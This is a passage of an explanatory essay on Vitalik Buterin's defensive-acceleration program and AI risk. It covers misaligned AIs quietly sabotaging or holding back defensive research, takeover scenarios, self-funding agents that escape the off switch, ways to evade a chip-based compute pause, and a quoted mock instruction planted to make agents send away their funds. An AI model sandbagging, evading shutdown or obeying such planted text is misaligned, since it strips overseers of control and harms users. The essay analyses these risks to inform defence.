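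Kokotajlo shared Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI, thought hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier, and suspected that a real takeover would be messier than his own scenario. But he did not think the defenders would have the AIs that Buterin was counting on. In the scenario, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so politicians cannot have a slightly weaker but trustworthy AI adviser on their phones. The leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, and DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, because DeepCent raced just as hard. He added that even a secure power grid would not save France if Consensus-1 could send an army of robots.

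A reader, abramdemski, took this further. If AIs did most of the research, they would also develop the air filters, vaccines and security software. If the best AIs were misaligned and working together, they could fail to invent any defense that would stand in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Having more AI companies might not help if they all trained their AIs with similar methods and data.

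Another reader, Tom Davidson, thought that people could catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that a misaligned AI could appear to work on many defenses while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether the gaps were sinister. He compared this to how hard it is for the public to tell whether OpenAI is behaving responsibly. But he conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and supported d/acc.

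### What the disagreement depends on

Buterin and Yudkowsky agree that slower AI progress leaves more time to install defenses. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, commented that time alone is not enough. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Factories can already make air filters, but somebody has to pay for them before an emergency.

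They also differ over how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months was tolerable because equipment takes years to build and install. If, for example, a hostile AI needed 24 months to prepare its factories and drones, defenders who started six months later and needed 12 months to install their protections would be ready at month 18. On these invented numbers Davidson is right, provided the defenders are free to work. But in Kokotajlo's story the leader first uses its advantage for politics and mergers, so by month six there may be no independent defenders left. He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but that making an AI safe would probably delay a company by more than three months.

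Buterin's case for defense depends most on whether the defenders have AI they can trust. Narrowing the capability gap between advanced AIs does not help if all of them are misaligned, because people would only have more untrustworthy advisers. But if even one company has solved alignment, Buterin's program could let that company survive without being in first place. Defense therefore makes alignment less urgent for everyone except the defender, who still has to solve it.

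People can partly avoid this problem by installing defenses before any AI is powerful enough to sabotage them, and by choosing defenses they can check. They can test whether an ultraviolet lamp kills germs in a chamber. Software can come with a mathematical proof that it has no flaws of a certain kind, and a small, simple program can check the proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it. The reader Thane Ruthenis doubted that this would work against a superintelligence, which might exploit bugs in the checking program, or weaknesses in human thinking that lead people to misunderstand what a tool does. That is a good reason to prepare early, while the AIs that help are still weak enough to supervise.

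### Finding flaws and fixing them

Even defenders with trustworthy AI can struggle to use its help. Suppose a security team uses an AI to find a serious flaw in a programming language that millions of websites depend on, and finds it before any attacker does, as Buterin hopes defenders will.

But after one team finds the flaw, the owners of all those websites still have to act to fix it. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, and with AI they may move faster than the owners do. In Buterin's long-run picture, developers catch such flaws before release, but the world still runs on decades of older code. And the defenders in this example can rely on their AI, which Kokotajlo says they could not do against Consensus-1.

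### Buterin's position in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic and promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) presents Verdon's side as the view that going faster is the only way forward. According to a summary on Coinlive, Buterin said that he did not oppose human-level AI but would feel safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would not, and he was unsure whether humanity could choose the slower path. Besides defense, he has proposed legal liability for AI and, if that fails, a soft pause, which is a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI.

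By November he was arguing with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Some critics of the AI companies were urging employees who feared a catastrophe to resign and speak out, a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness." Alexander opposed it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice was a pause that included governments. His second was a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If neither happened, he wanted those companies to get as far ahead as they could and use the lead to make their AI safe, which he called plan C.

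In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that plan C is equivalent to openly racing for American dominance, since both start from "we are the good guys." He said he had only medium confidence in his views and thought anyone with more was "totally crazy." He also doubted that the leading company could stay in control under the pressure of a race. If several companies adopted plan C, each might see the others as the threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

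Buterin's alternative is to spread defensive AI widely and to split a powerful model's weights among different countries, so no organization holds a complete copy. That would make it harder for a company or government to seize power with the model. It would help less against a misaligned model that all the countries had agreed to run.

Buterin also has some sympathy for the developers of open-weight models. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that public weights reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people access to defensive tools. Public weights also give attackers the same access, and Yonathan Arbel, another reader of the AI 2027 exchange, had pointed out that people already modify open models to remove their safeguards. Software defenders can at least run the same model on their own code before anyone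 attacks it, but in biology an attacker might need only one germ, while defenders would have to protect the air in millions of buildings.

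## Blockchains as a brake on AI and as a resource for it

Air filters and secure software take years to install, and some people in AI safety objected that there might not be enough time. They expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. In *d/acc*, a follow-up to his first essay on the program, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had heard. He admitted he had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build dangerous AI, and described the rules he would support if superintelligence might be only five years away.

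### Liability

Buterin distrusts rules tied too closely to current technology. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had rejected the complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, but he came to think a cost threshold was fragile. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. He also considered militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

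His first choice is therefore liability, which lets victims sue over the harm. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would prefer tools that follow instructions to agents that act on their own. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he is also willing to hold developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable. His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory that makes DNA would then have a reason to secure its machines even if it had nothing to do with AI.

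Liability deters a company less as the possible harm grows beyond what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, a thousand times less. After an AI takeover, there would be no court to sue in. Liability probably helps most by making ordinary equipment harder to hack before any AI is strong enough to attempt a takeover.

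### The soft pause

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would fall back on what Bitcoinist quotes him as calling "a global 'soft pause' button" on industrial-scale hardware. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Governments could prepare by registering AI chips and checking their locations, but Buterin also describes a version that builds the control into the chips.

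That version relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can use the public key to check that the signer approved a message. Each industrial AI chip would come with a trusted component that checks for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The chip would run for another week only if all three had signed.

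Suppose the bodies sign a short message each week, such as "AI chips may run in week 20." Two of them sign, but the third refuses because it has seen evidence that a new model is trying to escape its developer's control. Data centers pass the two signatures on to their chips, but the third is missing, so the chips stop when their permission for week 19 runs out. Chips in California, in Shenzhen and on an air force base all stop at the same moment. If the third body is satisfied a month later, it signs for week 24 and the chips can start again.

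The third body could not make an exception for a favored company, because the message does not identify a specific device. A signature that lets one chip run will work on every other chip once someone copies it. The three bodies could still agree to give their signatures secretly to one army, which would keep them to itself. To prevent this, the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. Buterin treats this proof as optional. The blockchain would make the signatures public, but three central institutions would hold the power to stop the chips.

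Requiring all three signatures makes the brake easy to pull. If each body had a 30% chance of missing a real danger or giving in to pressure, and they judged independently, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time. The cost is more false alarms. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of wrongly withholding its signature, through a quarrel or a lost key, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be

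1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 0.14.

A shutdown would also stop every ordinary service that runs on the same chips, so governments and companies would put heavy pressure on the bodies to sign. An attacker who destroyed one body's key could switch off the AI that defenders were using.

Buterin argues that the hardware lock would do developers little harm until someone used it. People would resist putting the same lock in laptops, he says, because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. Inspectors could check chips at random, and exempting the military would be harder with a hardware lock than with a law.

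### What a pause would buy

A soft pause gives people time to work on alignment and install defenses, though it does not itself align any AI. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. Yudkowsky wants a halt that lasts until somebody knows how to align a superintelligence.

During the pause, developers would keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Researchers estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen roughly threefold each year. At that pace, better methods would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow this progress, though help from AI might speed it up. Existing models could also keep running on the remaining chips. A 99% cut would reduce a million copies of an AI to 10,000, which might still be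 enough to do serious damage. Buterin hopes such a cut could decide a fast-moving fight between a runaway AI and the humans trying to stop it.

The brake would need years of preparation, because the chips already in use have no lock. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock from today, the old chips would still supply a tenth of the total after 3.3 years and a hundredth after 6.6. On the six-year timetable that worried Buterin's critics, a 90% cut in computing power would become possible about halfway through, but a 99% cut would not be possible until after the six years had passed.

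Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could in principle require the lock. But the United States and China would both have to agree, and each would need some assurance that the other was not secretly making unlocked chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China. Buterin considers that risky and wants any limits to apply to everyone equally, which is fairer but gives every major power a veto.

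Training spread over many sites would make the unlocked chips more useful. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place exchange results after every step, and internet connections are too slow for that. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange the whole model after every step, they would spend 94% of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the waiting falls to 3%. Developers have trained models with billions of parameters this way across several countries, although the runs they published through 2025 used far less computing power than those of the largest laboratories.

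Decentralized training adds no computing power to the world, so it could not undo a 99% cut. But it would let people combine the chips that a pause had missed, and inspectors would find fifty small sites harder to spot than one large data center. Some blockchain projects already pay people in tokens for lending their machines to decentralized training. Blockchains could therefore be used both to carry the signatures that enforce a pause and to pay for getting around it.

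Buterin calls liability and the pause stopgaps because he thinks whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### AI agents with wallets

A blockchain could also supply an AI with money. That worry was behind the question that the Bankless hosts planned to ask Yudkowsky but dropped. A bank asks for identification and can freeze an account. But on a typical blockchain, anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend its coins, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person.

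AI agents already have such wallets. Luna, a virtual pop idol run by an AI program, controls one. White's *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* quotes a news report about a tool from Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, that lets agents hold funds, make payments and trade independently. White, a critic of the industry, follows the quotation with a mock instruction telling any agent reading it that the best possible investment is to send her all its assets. An agent that obeys whatever it reads could lose its funds to an instruction like this.

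The Automaton project is more ambitious. According to CryptoRank, its developer Sigil Wen announced on 17 February 2026 an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human." Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains the commercial appeal. Capable agents are expensive to run and their owners normally pay, but an Automaton would have to cover its own costs.

Wen's "self-improves" can mean much less than the runaway process Yudkowsky described. An agent that pays a laboratory for access to a model can rewrite its own instructions and tools, but it can't make the model smarter, and the laboratory can cut it off. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines would be harder to stop, especially if it had paid to run copies of itself elsewhere.

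Buterin publicly objected to the project. CryptoRank reports that he warned against removing AI from human feedback, and EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes his concern that more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase systemic risk. Bankless wanted more such experiments in controlled settings, but thought his skepticism of agents without meaningful human oversight was warranted.

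A crypto wallet probably makes the least difference to the most dangerous AI. The superintelligence in Yudkowsky's scenario has to order DNA and pay someone to mix it, but an AI that clever could persuade a person to open a bank account. A wallet makes more difference to a weaker agent, which would otherwise shut down when its owner stopped paying. Self-funding removes that simple off switch while agents are still weak enough for people to control.

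### Would AIs with property leave people alone?

Guive Assadi argues, much as Hanson does, that AIs owning property under the same rules as humans would have reason to leave people and their savings alone.

A simple model shows when this might work. Suppose that humans own a share h of the world's wealth, AIs own the rest, and the AIs act together and care only about wealth. By seizing everything humans own, the AIs gain h. But the seizure also makes other property less secure, which destroys a fraction d of the AIs' own wealth and costs them d(1 − h). They leave humans alone if

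d(1 − h) > h, or d > h / (1 − h).

If humans own half of everything, even losing all their own wealth would only cancel out what the AIs gained by robbing humans. If humans own 10%, the AIs need to fear losing more than about 11% of their own wealth to be deterred, and if humans own 1%, just over 1%. The argument therefore works best when humans are relatively poor, since the AIs have less to gain by robbing them.

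The main reply is that d might be close to zero, because AIs could agree to rob only outsiders, as the European powers did at the Berlin Conference. Crypto's rules also let a thief who obtains someone's private key move the coins just as the owner could, so AIs could rob people by hacking or deceiving them without damaging the system that protects their own savings.

A blockchain offers some protection against open confiscation, because a government cannot move coins without the key. But on Ethereum, the holders of the staked coins decide which blocks become final. If Hanson is right that AIs would win most of the economic contest, they could eventually own most of those coins.

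### AI and the security of signatures

The soft pause and crypto wallets both depend on signatures that nobody can forge. Many of today's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Governments want to replace them with post-quantum methods, mostly based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late 2026, AI companies reported discoveries that bear on both kinds of signature.

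On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, for attacking certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm falls far short of breaking ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for digital signatures. The attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest version of the standard.

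The panel was concerned about how the new algorithm's running time grows. For one family of lattices, it grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n measures the size of each component and c is a constant. Written as a power of two, that is 2^(c × 64) for n = 256 and 2^(c × 81) for n = 512. Doubling n therefore raises the exponent by only 27%, whereas exponential growth would double it. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether breaking the standard will then take less computation. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes.

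A warning two days later may have more urgent consequences. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some common in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and it does not currently approve any of them for those systems.

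Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, reasons similarly and suspects that Bitcoin's curve may share the weakness. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, one of these curves. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it had singled out that curve. The inference is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed an attack. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

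Anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could empty other people's wallets, so an AI with that ability would not need to earn money. Ethereum itself is also exposed, because its stakers endorse blocks with signatures from a family on the NSA's list. Ethereum researcher Justin Drake thinks AI could expose further weaknesses within months. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports that a proposed upgrade would replace the network's current signature schemes.

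A forger could keep the chips running despite the soft pause by signing for the body that had refused. Requiring three signatures would not help much if all three used the same vulnerable mathematics. Replacing the signature method might also be difficult. Garrett points out that most of the security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only two types of key, one of which is P-256. An AI chip's lock could be designed to accept new signature methods, but an attacker might then use the update channel to remove the lock. Without such updates, the original methods would have to stay secure for as long as the chip was in use.

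The panel that reviewed Anthropic's results recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and making them easy to replace. Combining methods would be practical for a soft pause, which needs only three signatures a week and could use slow, bulky ones. Each body could sign once with a lattice method and once with a method built from hash functions, which scramble data so that it is hard to recover. A chip that required both signatures would stay locked unless a forger could break both methods.
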